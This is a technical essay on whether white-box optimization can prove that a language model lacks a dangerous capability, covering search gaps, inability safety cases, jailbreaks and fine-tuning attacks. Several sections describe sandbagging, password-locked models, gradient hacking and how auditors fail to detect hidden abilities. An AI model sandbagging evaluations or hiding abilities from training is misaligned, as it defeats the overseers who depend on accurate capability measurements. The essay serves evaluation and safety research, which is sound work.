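# Whether white-box optimization can certify that a model lacks a capability

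## What it means to say that a model lacks a capability

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Developers and government institutes run these tests to find out, for instance, whether a model could help someone attack a computer network. A high score means that stricter safeguards are needed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind would typically use a low score to argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the necessary abilities, and that no mitigations are necessary. This is an inability argument. It is one type of safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

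Testers who find no capability may not have tried hard enough, and Shah and colleagues concede that a bad actor may put in much more effort than they do. White-box optimization is a way of trying harder. An evaluator with access to the model's internals can have an algorithm search for the conditions under which the model performs best, while an outsider would have to guess at them. If that search also finds nothing, whether the evaluator can conclude that the model is unable to do the task depends first on what "unable" means.

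### Inside the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and many layers of arithmetic turn those lists into a score for every token that might come next. The weights are the numbers in that arithmetic, often billions of them, that are set during training and then stay fixed. The activations are the intermediate results, which differ with every input. A gradient lists, for each number that someone might change, how fast a chosen output would rise or fall as that number changes. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, and an evaluator can use them to search for changes that raise or lower the output.

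Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify audits by what the auditor may touch. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's probabilities for the next token. White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients, and also the freedom to fine-tune the model, which means to train it further, usually on a small set of chosen examples. (Usage varies a little. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts the source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues put them in a separate class.)

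White-box access helps mainly by letting an evaluator compute gradients, which show in advance which small changes will help, for thousands of numbers at once. An evaluator who can only query a model has to change a prompt and then check whether the new one did better. Some black-box methods try to estimate gradients from many queries, which Casper and colleagues regard as an inefficient version of the white-box search.

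The evaluator can point the optimizer at the input, at the activations or at the weights.

A search over inputs keeps the model fixed and optimizes the prompt. Tokens are discrete, so the prompt can't be adjusted in arbitrarily small steps, and some algorithms use gradients to decide which token swaps to try. Others optimize the embeddings directly and then look for real tokens close to the result. An optimized embedding may not match any token, in which case no user could type it.

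In a search over activations, the evaluator keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model's intermediate results as it runs. The argument for this is that some failures are easier to find this way, because the inner layers represent the relevant concepts more abstractly than the text does.

In a search over weights, the evaluator changes the model itself, normally by fine-tuning. Developers often try to train harmful abilities away, but Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a few new examples brought them back.

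### True ability, measured ability and the search gap

Call the search space S: the set of inputs, activation changes or weight changes that the optimizer may try. Fix a task and a scoring rule, and write u(s) for the model's score on the whole task at a point s of S, from 0 for total failure to 1 for complete success. The true ability of the model over S is the highest score that any point reaches:

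A(S) = max u(s), taken over every s in S.

An optimizer examines only some of these points, say s₁ to sₙ, and reports the best score among them:

M = max { u(s₁), …, u(sₙ) }.

Every point the optimizer tried belongs to S, so M can never exceed A(S). The difference, A(S) − M, is the search gap, which is zero when the optimizer found the best point and positive otherwise. An evaluator who reports M = 0.2 cannot tell from this result alone whether the model can do no better, which would mean a gap of zero, or scores 0.9 at a prompt the optimizer never reached, which would mean a gap of 0.7.

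Evaluators estimate u(s) from a limited number of test questions, so the highest of a thousand noisy estimates will partly reflect luck. The evaluator should score the highest-scoring point again on fresh questions before treating M as a score that the model reaches.

Search gaps occur even with full access to gradients, and a harmless example is long multiplication. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), a transformer trained with standard fine-tuning never learned how distant digits of the two numbers affect each other, and its error on the middle digits of the product stopped falling. After the researchers added a training signal that made it predict a running partial sum, the model reached perfect accuracy. Weights that multiply correctly therefore existed all along, but ordinary gradient descent on the standard objective did not find them.

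M is a lower bound on the model's ability, which means the true ability is proved to be at least M. An argument that the model lacks a capability needs an upper bound, a value that the true ability is proved not to exceed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations establish only lower bounds. Their example is a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. Another team then put the same model in a better scaffold, the program that feeds a model its inputs and acts on its outputs, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

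That jump is a strong reason not to treat 5% as a ceiling. Some of it may be a search gap, meaning that the first team could have found a better prompt but didn't. Much of it probably comes from a larger S, since the original test did not include the scaffold or the repeated attempts. Enlarging a search space can only raise A(S) or leave it unchanged, so an upper bound for a small space need not hold in a larger one.

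### One success against every possible failure

Saying that a model can do a task means that at least one point of S reaches some threshold score t. One such point proves the claim, and anyone with access can check it by running the model. The claim that the model cannot do the task means that every point of S scores below t. A single counterexample refutes this claim, and failed attempts prove it only if they cover all of S.

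Evaluators usually cannot test every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of twenty tokens, and real prompts run to thousands. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) says that a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt. The paper also concludes that it is hard to show a model does not possess a capability, because the prompt that works may be hard to find. If such a prompt exists but an evaluator does not know it, the capability is hidden from that evaluator.

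The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose, roughly, that a model is able to do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. Under their evaluation protocol, the evaluator tries several sets of conditions, then concludes that the model is able if some set works and unable if no such set exists. Success in one of the tested sets shows that the model is able, but failure in all of them doesn't show that it is unable, because an untested set might work.

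Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. With white-box access, someone might in principle reason from the weights to a statement about all inputs at once, because the weights, the input and the sampling procedure together determine everything the model will do. But a gradient search still tests points one after another, though in a better order, rather than reasoning about all inputs at once.

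### What has to be stated first

Whether a model "cannot do long multiplication" may depend on which prompts the test allows. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was asked for 299 × 89, 378 × 64 and 952 × 76 and got only the last one right. It got all three right when the prompt also listed the elementary skills and worked through an example step by step. Three products are far too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the same weights can score differently depending on whether the test allows only the plain question or also the worked example.

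One could fairly object that the longer prompt taught the model something. Greenblatt and colleagues exclude prompts that supply the capability being tested. For example, a prompt for translating French words may tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French-English dictionary. Harding and Sharadin give a starker example, in which the user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34. The correct answer is not evidence that the model can add. A worked multiplication of other numbers falls between these cases, and the evaluator has to decide whether S includes it. Excluding prompts that supply the capability matters in practice because an optimizer that can choose a new prompt for every question can write the answer into the prompt. Requiring the same point s for the whole task, including questions held back from the search,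 prevents this.

The same difficulty is worse when the weights can change. Fine-tuning may surface an ability that the model already had or teach it a new one, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a mathematical framework for telling the two apart. If S contains every possible setting of the weights, A(S) describes what the architecture could learn, regardless of which model we started with. A claim about a particular model therefore needs a limit on how much the weights can change, such as a cap on the number of training examples or the amount of computation.

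The model and the optimizer also need budgets. The model's budget sets how many tokens of written reasoning and how many attempts it is allowed for each answer. The optimizer's budget limits its search, and affects M but not A(S). The right budgets depend on the purpose of the evaluation. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured mathematical ability with all written reasoning forbidden because it wanted to know how much a model can work out unseen. An evaluator worried about ordinary users would have no reason to forbid written reasoning.

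A claim that a model lacks a capability must also specify the limits of the task, such as the length of the numbers to be multiplied. In *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal comparison, no model correctly multiplied two nine-digit numbers in May 2025, though many managed shorter ones. In a June 2026 update, three newer models got every product right.

The definition also needs a threshold of reliability, because a program that emits random tokens will occasionally print a correct product, and nobody would say it can multiply. Harding and Sharadin add that the threshold depends on the capability, and that for some harmful ones a single success may be cause for concern. Taking the maximum over S is also a choice about how to define capability. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that every benchmark score presupposes a theory of capability, and the versions they test define ability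 as an average over the natural ways of phrasing a question. That average suits someone who wants to know how well a model will serve typical users. It doesn't suit a safety evaluator, who has to assume that somebody will look for the best phrasing, because a model that does poorly on average can still excel at its best point in S.

The claim "The model cannot multiply" is too vague to be true or false. A definite version might be: "Given any one prompt of up to 200 tokens, no written working and a single attempt, this model correctly answers fewer than 10% of products of two five-digit numbers."

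### Absent, untriggered or withheld

A low score can mean that the ability is absent: no point of S brings it out, and A(S) is low.

A model can also fail a test because the test did not trigger an ability it has. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked Qwen3.5-397B to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers, with ten solved examples in the prompt and no room for written working. It got 90.6% right. When they inserted a fixed list of irrelevant words, such as names of animals or fruits, the model abandoned its short answer format and produced long outputs, and accuracy dropped to nearly zero. An evaluator who ran only the version with the inserted words could have wrongly concluded that the model was unable to multiply these numbers.

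A model may also have an ability but withhold it. Researchers use the term sandbagging for a model's deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. The model need not have planned this itself, since a developer could train it to underperform in order to mislead auditors. Researchers create similar behavior in test models called password-locked models, which they train to show an ability only when the prompt contains a given string.

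It is difficult to tell these causes apart from a model's behaviour alone. Clinical psychologists who suspect a patient of faking a memory problem use multiple-choice tests. Someone who does not know the answers scores at chance, so a score well below chance indicates that the patient knows them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies this test to small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions rather than avoid the correct answers, which removes the below-chance pattern that the test relies on.

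Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether human investigators could identify models that withhold capabilities. One team prepared five models, some trained to underperform under certain conditions and others harmless but given odd habits as a distraction. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to tell them apart using transcripts, prompts and readings of the activations. It classified one of the five correctly, and two after a further 80 hours with permission to train the models. One team and five models are too few to give a reliable error rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, but the result does not support the idea that skilled auditors will recognise withholding.

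The definition of A(S) does not depend on why a model fails. If some point of S brings the ability out, A(S) is high and M is low whether the ability was untriggered or withheld. The reason still matters to the evaluator, because an accidental failure may well disappear when the prompt changes, while a withheld ability can stay hidden under every prompt that looks like a test.

### Certificates and evidence

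A certificate is a proof that no point in a stated search space S scores above a stated number U, that is, A(S) ≤ U. Another person can verify the proof without trusting whoever produced it.

A limit on a model's capability is easy to certify when the space of prompts is small enough to test completely. For example, an evaluator could test two-digit multiplication on a model run deterministically, using fifty fixed prompt templates and all 8,100 ordered pairs of numbers. Running all 405,000 cases shows exactly how well the best template does. If it gets 30% of the products right, then 30% is an upper bound for that space, and the search gap is zero because the evaluator skipped nothing. The bound does not cover a fifty-first template. Nobody can run every case in a space of 10¹⁰⁰ prompts, so a proof would have to come from mathematical limits on the calculation.

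Evidence is weaker and far more common. It makes a claim more or less probable but leaves open that the claim is false. A gradient search that fails over a large space produces evidence, which consists of M and whatever reasons the evaluator has to think the optimizer would have found a better point if one existed.

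## The argument that a failed search sets an upper limit on ability

When a search over a large space fails, the evaluator knows the optimizer's best score M but not how far the true ability might lie above it. For many tasks, one could argue that the gap is small because a serious attempt at training would have brought the ability out. *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* proposes more generally that if a model is not wildly superhuman, existing training methods can, with rare exceptions, get it to do any task that it is able to do and that people can check. Its example is a computer whose screen would show a blue banana only if someone had hacked it. An evaluator who has no idea how to hack the computer can still see whether the banana appears and reward the model when it does. If the banana never appears, the hypothesis implies that the model probably cannot hack that computer.

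"Probably" is weaker than an upper bound. To get a proof from a failed search, the evaluator needs four premises.

### The four premises

Let d be one way of using the model after release, including the prompt, the tools and any further training. Let v(d) be the model's score on the real dangerous task under d, and T the score at which the model becomes dangerous. Evaluators usually cannot run the real task, so they substitute a test task, on which the model scores u(d), and set a threshold t for that score. The optimizer maximizes a surrogate for the test score, J, such as the probability the model gives to a correct answer.

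1. Inclusion: for every d that could occur in deployment, the search space S contains a point s where the model does at least as well on the test task, so that u(s) ≥ u(d).
2. Target: every point of S with a test score of t or more has a surrogate score of j or more.
3. Optimization: the optimizer's best surrogate score is at most ε below the highest in S.
4. Extrapolation: if the model would reach T on the real task under some d, it would reach t on the test task under the same d.

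Suppose the optimizer's best surrogate score is below j − ε, but the model would be dangerous under some d. By extrapolation, the model would score at least t on the test task under d. By inclusion, some point of S also scores at least t. By the target premise, that point has a surrogate score of at least j, so by the optimization premise the optimizer must have found a score of at least j − ε. This contradicts the supposition that its best score is lower, so no such d exists, and v(d) stays below T throughout deployment. For example, if j = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, a best surrogate score of 0.3 means that no point in S has a surrogate score above 0.4, while a dangerous model would have a point at 0.8 or above.

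The argument is valid, so its conclusion is as reliable as its premises. If any premise is false, the search can also fail on a dangerous model.

Inclusion fails when a user does something after release that the search space left out. The scaffold that raised GPT-4 Turbo from 5% to 71% is an example. METR (2024), an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, notes that it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve, even if nobody outside the company can fine-tune the model. A search space that is too large does less harm, since its extra points can only cause false alarms. Readers often cannot check inclusion because capability claims in the academic literature typically do not state how the evaluators elicited the model (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

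The target premise can be false even if the optimizer works perfectly. Suppose J is the probability that the model writes one particular program for breaking into a server. A model that would write a different, equally effective program may score low on J everywhere in S.

The optimization premise fails when a good point exists and scores well on J, but the search stops somewhere else. This happened when ordinary training on long multiplication never reached the weights that multiply correctly.

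Extrapolation fails when the model can do the real task without being able to do the test task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue in *Declare and Justify* that success at the test task must be necessary for success at the dangerous one. For example, a low score on a test of whether a model can exploit a known software flaw doesn't rule out a break-in if the model could instead talk an employee out of a password. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify this premise for misuse if they understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for an AI system acting on its own, because the system might use a route that no human would think of.

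*Declare and Justify* also lists "adequate elicitation" as a single assumption, which covers the inclusion, target and optimization premises. These are better kept separate because evidence for one is often no evidence for another. Running the optimizer ten times longer, for example, makes the optimization premise more credible but does not add a scaffold missing from S. Another assumption on the paper's list, that the evaluators have thought of every relevant threat, falls outside the four premises. The proof covers only one dangerous task, and evaluators won't run a search for a task they haven't thought of.

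### What a successful attack proves

Researchers have run searches of this kind on image classifiers for years. An adversarial example is an image that the classifier gets wrong after an alteration so slight that a person would hardly notice it. An attack is an algorithm that searches for such alterations, usually by following gradients. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted alteration.

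Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 40 of 100 images. Each of the 40 altered images proves that the classifier fails there, so its robust accuracy on the 100 images is at most 60%, even if the attack is weak. An incomplete search can therefore set an upper bound on robust accuracy. An argument that a model lacks a capability also needs an upper bound, but an incomplete elicitation search does not provide one.

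An attack on an image classifier proves a minimum for its error rate, and a search for a capability likewise proves a minimum for the model's ability. The prompt, activation change or weight change that the evaluator tries corresponds to the altered image, and getting the model to do the task corresponds to fooling the classifier. If one prompt gets the model to do 40 of 100 tasks, the evaluator has proved that its ability is at least 40%, which means the share of tasks it cannot do is at most 60%. An argument for inability needs a lower bound on that share. The 60 failures do not supply one, because a better prompt might turn some of them into successes.

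Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, give definitions that make the problem precise. Write m for the classifier with weights θ, x for an image, y for its correct label, and ℓ for the loss, a number that is high when the classifier is wrong. N(x) is the set of permitted alterations of x. The true adversarial risk takes the worst alteration of each image and averages over images:

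L(θ) = average over (x, y) of [ the highest ℓ(m(x′), y) for any x′ in N(x) ].

Nobody can compute this for a realistic network, because finding the highest loss would mean examining all of N(x). Researchers therefore choose an adversary f, an algorithm that returns one altered image, and measure the surrogate risk:

L̂(θ, f) = average over (x, y) of ℓ(m(f(θ, x, y)), y).

The difference is the model's obscurity to the adversary:

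Obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f).

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, both risks are error rates. Suppose a harmful alteration exists for 90 of 100 images and the attack finds it for 40. Then L is 0.9, L̂ is 0.4 and the obscurity is 0.5. Robust accuracy measured with this attack would be 60%, but the true figure is 10%.

An ordinary test error is unbiased. A sample of images may be unusually easy or hard, but the resulting errors cancel on average and shrink as the sample grows. The surrogate risk can only be too low, because f returns a single member of N(x), and the loss there cannot exceed the highest loss in N(x). Testing on a million images would measure L̂ more precisely but would not change its distance from L.

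L corresponds to A(S), L̂ to M, and obscurity to the search gap. The match isn't perfect, since the adversary picks a new alteration for each image while A(S) requires one point for the whole task. A stronger attack can reveal that a gap was large. If f reaches an error rate of 0.4 and another attack reaches 0.85, the obscurity to f was at least 0.45. But the optimization premise asserts that the gap is small, and no attack can show that, however strong it is. Uesato and colleagues had reason to worry about this, since their own stronger attacks cut the accuracy of several published defences to near zero.

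They advise asking whether the evaluation would detect adversarial inputs if the model had any. They think researchers can often reason about this in advance, by asking whether the surrogate objective leads to the true one and whether the true one is smooth enough for gradients to be useful. For a capability search, these questions amount to whether the target and optimization premises hold.

### Standing in for a weaker opponent

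An evaluator who makes a more modest claim does not have to show that the search gap is small. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound on the score particular models will reach on a stated measure of risk in a stated deployment. To get this bound, the developer replaces each person or model it does not trust with a "bounding adversary" that is at least as dangerous, and measures what the adversary achieves.

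Let B be the best score that the real opponent will reach. The substitution argument requires only that B ≤ M. Suppose the true ability A(S) is 0.9, the evaluator's team finds a prompt that scores 0.3, and the attackers never get past 0.2. The search gap is large, at 0.6, but 0.3 is still a correct upper bound on what these attackers achieve. It may not hold for other attackers, because a more skilled one might find the prompt that scores 0.9 on the same model.

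Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of elicitation by whom or what the evaluator stands in for. In human-bounding elicitation, the evaluator's team stands in for attackers and sets an upper limit on what people could get out of the model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. The argument rests on comparing the team's labour and skill with the attackers'. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for instance, is probably larger than the whole pool of lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and probably more skilled. Developers can investigate this comparison without knowing the model's true ability, but they should count the attackers' efforts together, because a single success would prove the bound wrong.

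White-box access is most useful here when the weights stay secret, because the evaluator can then use gradients and fine-tuning while outsiders can only send prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether this advantage is large enough for fine-tuning to give a cautious estimate of what prompts could recover. They used 65 versions of a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that developers had trained to lose hazardous biological knowledge. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much of the knowledge as the best of five prompt-based attacks. It also matched or beat a separate attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team had no access to, on 60 of the 65.

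That is good evidence for a rule of thumb, but an evaluator who took the fine-tuning score as a ceiling would have been wrong about five models. The 65 versions also came from one base model and only eight training methods. But on the original model, from which nothing had been removed, the best prompt-based attack scored higher on the biology test (75%) than the best attack on the activations or weights (71%). Fine-tuning may be the stronger method mainly when there is suppressed knowledge to recover.

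The comparison of labour and skill also holds only if the deployment stays the same. Scaffolds and training methods improve, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble a team to stand in for the entire machine learning research community. Its remedy is to repeat the evaluation as methods advance, which works only if the developer still controls the model. OpenAI gave up that control when it released the weights of its gpt-oss model. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. The result was less capable than OpenAI o3, a closed model below the company's "High" risk level, and this contributed to the decision to release. The test is evidence about attackers who use the training methods of 2025.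 If those methods improve, OpenAI can repeat the test but cannot take the weights back.

Generalization-bounding elicitation deals with a different possibility, that something in deployment will bring out dangerous behaviour the model did not show in testing. The main case is a model that sandbags. The evaluator replaces the model with a version meant to behave at least as dangerously, usually by fine-tuning it on the dangerous task. With no labour or skill to compare, the evaluator has to show that the fine-tuned version does at least as well as the original would in deployment, but nobody knows how well the original would do.

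An argument that fine-tuning has removed sandbagging needs three claims, and Redwood Research describes how each could be false. First, a model that would underperform on the test tasks must also underperform on the training tasks. This could be false if, for example, ten dangerous tasks are split evenly between the two sets and the model holds back only on colluding with other models, which falls in the test set. Second, the training signal must penalise underperformance. Human demonstrations may not do this if the model's best strategy is unlike a human's, since imitating people would make the model worse. Third, training must remove the behaviour it penalises, which a handful of expensive examples may not do.

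Evan Hubinger is more optimistic. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* he argues that it would be hard for a deceptive model to hide an ability while being fine-tuned on it, since this would probably require advanced "gradient hacking", in which a model deliberately interferes with its own training. Redwood Research agrees that gradient hacking would be difficult, but worries more about ordinary training failures, which can happen even when the model isn't trying to hide anything.

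### Where the two positions disagree

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, and that more thorough testing won't change this as long as evaluators measure ability by observing behaviour. They point out that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the best possible result. A model can also learn from its prompt, so one that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skill during use.

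*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) supports them with a theorem. If one model can tell apart all the inputs that a weaker model can, then some way of responding would reproduce the weaker model's behaviour exactly, and no test of behaviour alone could distinguish the two. The theorem does not show that the stronger model could work out those responses. It also applies only to a fixed model. Fine-tuning changes the model, so the theorem does not cover a search over weights, though such a search may still fail.

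The two sides disagree less about misuse than they appear to. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators need to consider only what humans could elicit, and that evaluators could in principle assess misuse by outperforming the attackers. This is the same idea as human-bounding elicitation. Part of the dispute is over the term "upper bound", which Redwood Research applies to a measure of risk in one deployment and Barnett and Thiergart apply to the model's capabilities in general. Barnett and Thiergart are also more pessimistic about what evaluators can do in practice. They expect evaluators to outperform amateurs but perhaps not governments, think current evaluations very likely miss important abilities, and warn that evaluators lose their advantage if someone steals the weights.

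The main disagreement is about models that act on their own. Barnett and Thiergart accept that fine-tuning might expose sandbagging where people can supply training data, such as known software flaws, but argue that there are no examples to train on for abilities that humans lack. The blue banana example partly answers this, because people can reward a success they recognise, even if they couldn't produce it themselves. But reward strengthens only what the model tries, so it can't help if the model never attempts the right strategy.

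Redwood Research treats the matter as a messy empirical question. It proposes building models with known hidden abilities and testing whether elicitation recovers them. It names three limitations. Developers deliberately made all of the test models underperform, so a model that came to sandbag during normal training might respond differently. A model might also sandbag the test of the elicitation method, for example by hiding an ability to interfere with its own training. And nobody can test whether elicitation recovers an ability that nobody has observed. Barnett and Thiergart are therefore right about autonomous models in the strict sense of "upper bound". A bound requires the optimization premise to hold for the model the developer wants to release, and success on a hundred test models would only be evidence that it usually holds. Redwood Research would reply that a developer has to decide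 anyway, and that a tested elicitation method is a better basis for the decision than an untested one.

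## Turning a capability into something an optimizer can maximize

The target premise requires that wherever the model does well on the test task, it also scores well on the surrogate J. This is easy to arrange with an image classifier, which computes a number for every possible label. These numbers change smoothly with the pixels, so an attack can follow the gradient to raise the number for a wrong label.

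To fix a bug in a large program, by contrast, the model reads files, writes a command, receives the output and writes another, and perhaps a hundred steps later a set of automatic tests passes or fails. Gradients cannot pass through most of this process. The model picks one token at a time, and a slight change in the probabilities either leaves the pick unchanged or abruptly replaces it. The compiler and the tests are outside the model. The result is also a single pass or fail, so a prompt that gets ninety-nine steps right may score the same as one that gets none right. An evaluator who wants to use gradients has to maximize something other than the test result.

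### Raising the probability of a chosen text

The usual choice is the probability that the model writes a target text, which the evaluator fixes in advance. Let x be the task and y₁, …, yₖ the tokens of the target. The surrogate at a point s is

J(s) = log P(y₁ | s, x) + log P(y₂ | s, x, y₁) + … + log P(yₖ | s, x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

If the target has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the whole target has probability 0.36 and J is about −1.02. J reaches its maximum of 0 when the model is certain to write the target.

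This objective takes little compute because the evaluator feeds the model the earlier tokens of the target instead of having the model generate them, so one pass gives every term. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) explain in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that scoring text the model generates would mean running the model once per token and tracing gradients back through all of the runs.

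On long tasks, the shortcut tests whether a model given the correct first ninety steps can continue a good solution, which may be much easier than reaching one. J also measures the probability of only one wording. Suppose a prompt makes the model write one of 1,000 equally good programs, each with probability 0.001. The model succeeds every time, but J for any one program is only −6.9. The evaluator could lower the threshold j to allow for this, but would need to know how many good solutions there are and how the model divides its probability among them.

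### Willingness and competence

Many searches use only an opening phrase as the target, such as an agreement to help. Carlini and colleagues did this because they found that a model usually continues with harmful text once it has begun. The few exceptions included a model that produced an insult and then explained that it was joking.

An opening phrase tests whether the model is willing to attempt a task, not whether it can do the task well. In one demonstration by Carlini and colleagues, a model refused a question about getting away with murder, then complied when the question came with an optimized image. Its advice was poor, which they say is probably because "the model is not competent".

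A high J doesn't even show that the model is willing. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, describe a prompt that made a small model more than 60% likely to start with the target phrase, but the model then finished the answer harmlessly. They call the objective inconsistent because raising it doesn't necessarily bring the attack closer to success, so the attack could fail even if a perfect optimizer maximized the objective.

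An evaluator who mistakes a willing but incompetent answer for a sign of danger raises a false alarm. The greater risk to an inability argument is the opposite mistake, concluding that the model lacks an ability it has. This can happen when the evaluator tests the model on the real task using the prompt that maximized willingness, because the prompt itself may have made the model worse at the task and caused the low score.

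Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They then applied eight jailbreaks (methods of getting past a refusal) and recorded how often the model answered and how often its answers were right. The jailbreak tax is (B − C) / B, where B is the original model's accuracy and C is the accuracy of the answers it gives when jailbroken. The largest tax was 92%, which would reduce an original accuracy of 94% to about 8%.

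Instructing the model to answer the forbidden questions, or fine-tuning it to do so, left its accuracy largely intact, so it still had the ability. How often a jailbreak got an answer was not clearly related to how much it reduced accuracy. On one set of questions, two of the methods got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, while accuracy fell by as much as 26% across the methods tested.

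Newer models may lose less capability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models and found an average loss of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for larger models in the Llama family. The stronger Claude models may have lost less partly because they were better at decoding ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used. Losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, the average loss was about 40%, even for a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful, so the loss remains a problem for evaluators of long tasks.

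An evaluator can check for the problem by running the optimized prompt on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If accuracy drops there too, the low score on the dangerous task is weak evidence of inability.

### Targets that contain the answer

A competence test that uses the full correct answer as the optimizer's target gives the optimizer that answer, so the model may only need to copy it.

Suppose the task is to factor 64,777, which is 211 × 307. The evaluator maximizes the probability of the text "211 × 307" over all prompts of twenty tokens and finds one that raises it to 0.98. That prompt may get the model to divide by one prime after another. It may also contain "211 × 307", or be a string of nonsense that happens to make those digits likely. The objective J is 0.98 in each case. To tell them apart, the evaluator can keep the prompt and change the number to 45,593. The model should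 answer 127 × 359 if the prompt brought out an ability to factor, but will probably write 211 × 307 again if the prompt only made that particular answer likely.

Far longer answers can leak when the search runs over embeddings. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, kept the weights of Llama-3.1-8B fixed and optimized one input vector, the size of a single token's embedding, to make the model likely to output a chosen text. From that vector, the model reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of prose. It also reproduced 792 tokens of randomly chosen words, which it could not have known or guessed. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes a similar procedure that stops when the model reproduces the text exactly or the search reaches its step limit.

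A search like this will rarely fail, even on a model that cannot factor anything. The evaluator would then almost never see the low value of J needed to argue that the model lacks the capability, and a high value would be weak evidence that the model has it.

Optimizing one prompt for many numbers at once makes copying harder, and we can roughly estimate how many are needed. There are 143 three-digit primes, so naming the smaller factor of a number like 64,777 takes about 7 bits of information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, so a twenty-token prompt has room, in principle, for about 46 answers. In the random-word experiment, Kuratov and colleagues measured a gain of roughly 4,500 bits from a single optimized vector, enough for over 600 answers. If the evaluator optimizes the prompt on only ten numbers, a perfect score on those ten could come entirely from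 copying.

Testing on held-out numbers, which the search did not use, is the more direct safeguard, but it can take many problems. Greenblatt and colleagues had 12,500 competition mathematics problems, so they could set aside 30% for elicitation and another 20% to measure the result. Few kinds of dangerous task have that many examples with known answers. If a model fails all of 20 held-out tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would require the model to fail all of about 300 tasks.

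The evaluator also has to choose how different the held-out tasks should be from the training tasks. If 211 × 307 is in the training set and 211 × 359 is in the test set, the prompt "try 211" will pass without any factoring. It would be safer if the two sets shared no primes. But if the tasks are very different, a failure may only mean that the prompt doesn't transfer.

Finally, the test uses one prompt for all its tasks. An attacker with a single target can tailor a prompt to it, using what is known about the target but not the solution. A low held-out score doesn't rule out that such prompts would work, so an evaluator worried about them would have to test a method of writing prompts rather than one fixed prompt.

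*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes training input vectors on a whole distribution of tasks and counting how many the model needs. If one vector is enough, it treats the ability as easily accessible. If no number is enough, it concludes only that the model's input interface may not support the behaviour. One vector can store hundreds of answers, so a small count is convincing only when the set of tasks is much too large to store.

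### Rewarding final success

Evaluators can do without a target text by letting the model attempt the task, checking the result and rewarding success. This is reinforcement learning. If R(y) is the reward for a response y, the objective is the average reward over the responses the model would give at s. Its gradient is, up to a constant factor,

average over y of [ R(y) × ∇ log P(y | s, x) ],

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to whatever the evaluator is changing. The reward itself needs no gradient, so it can come from a compiler or a set of tests.

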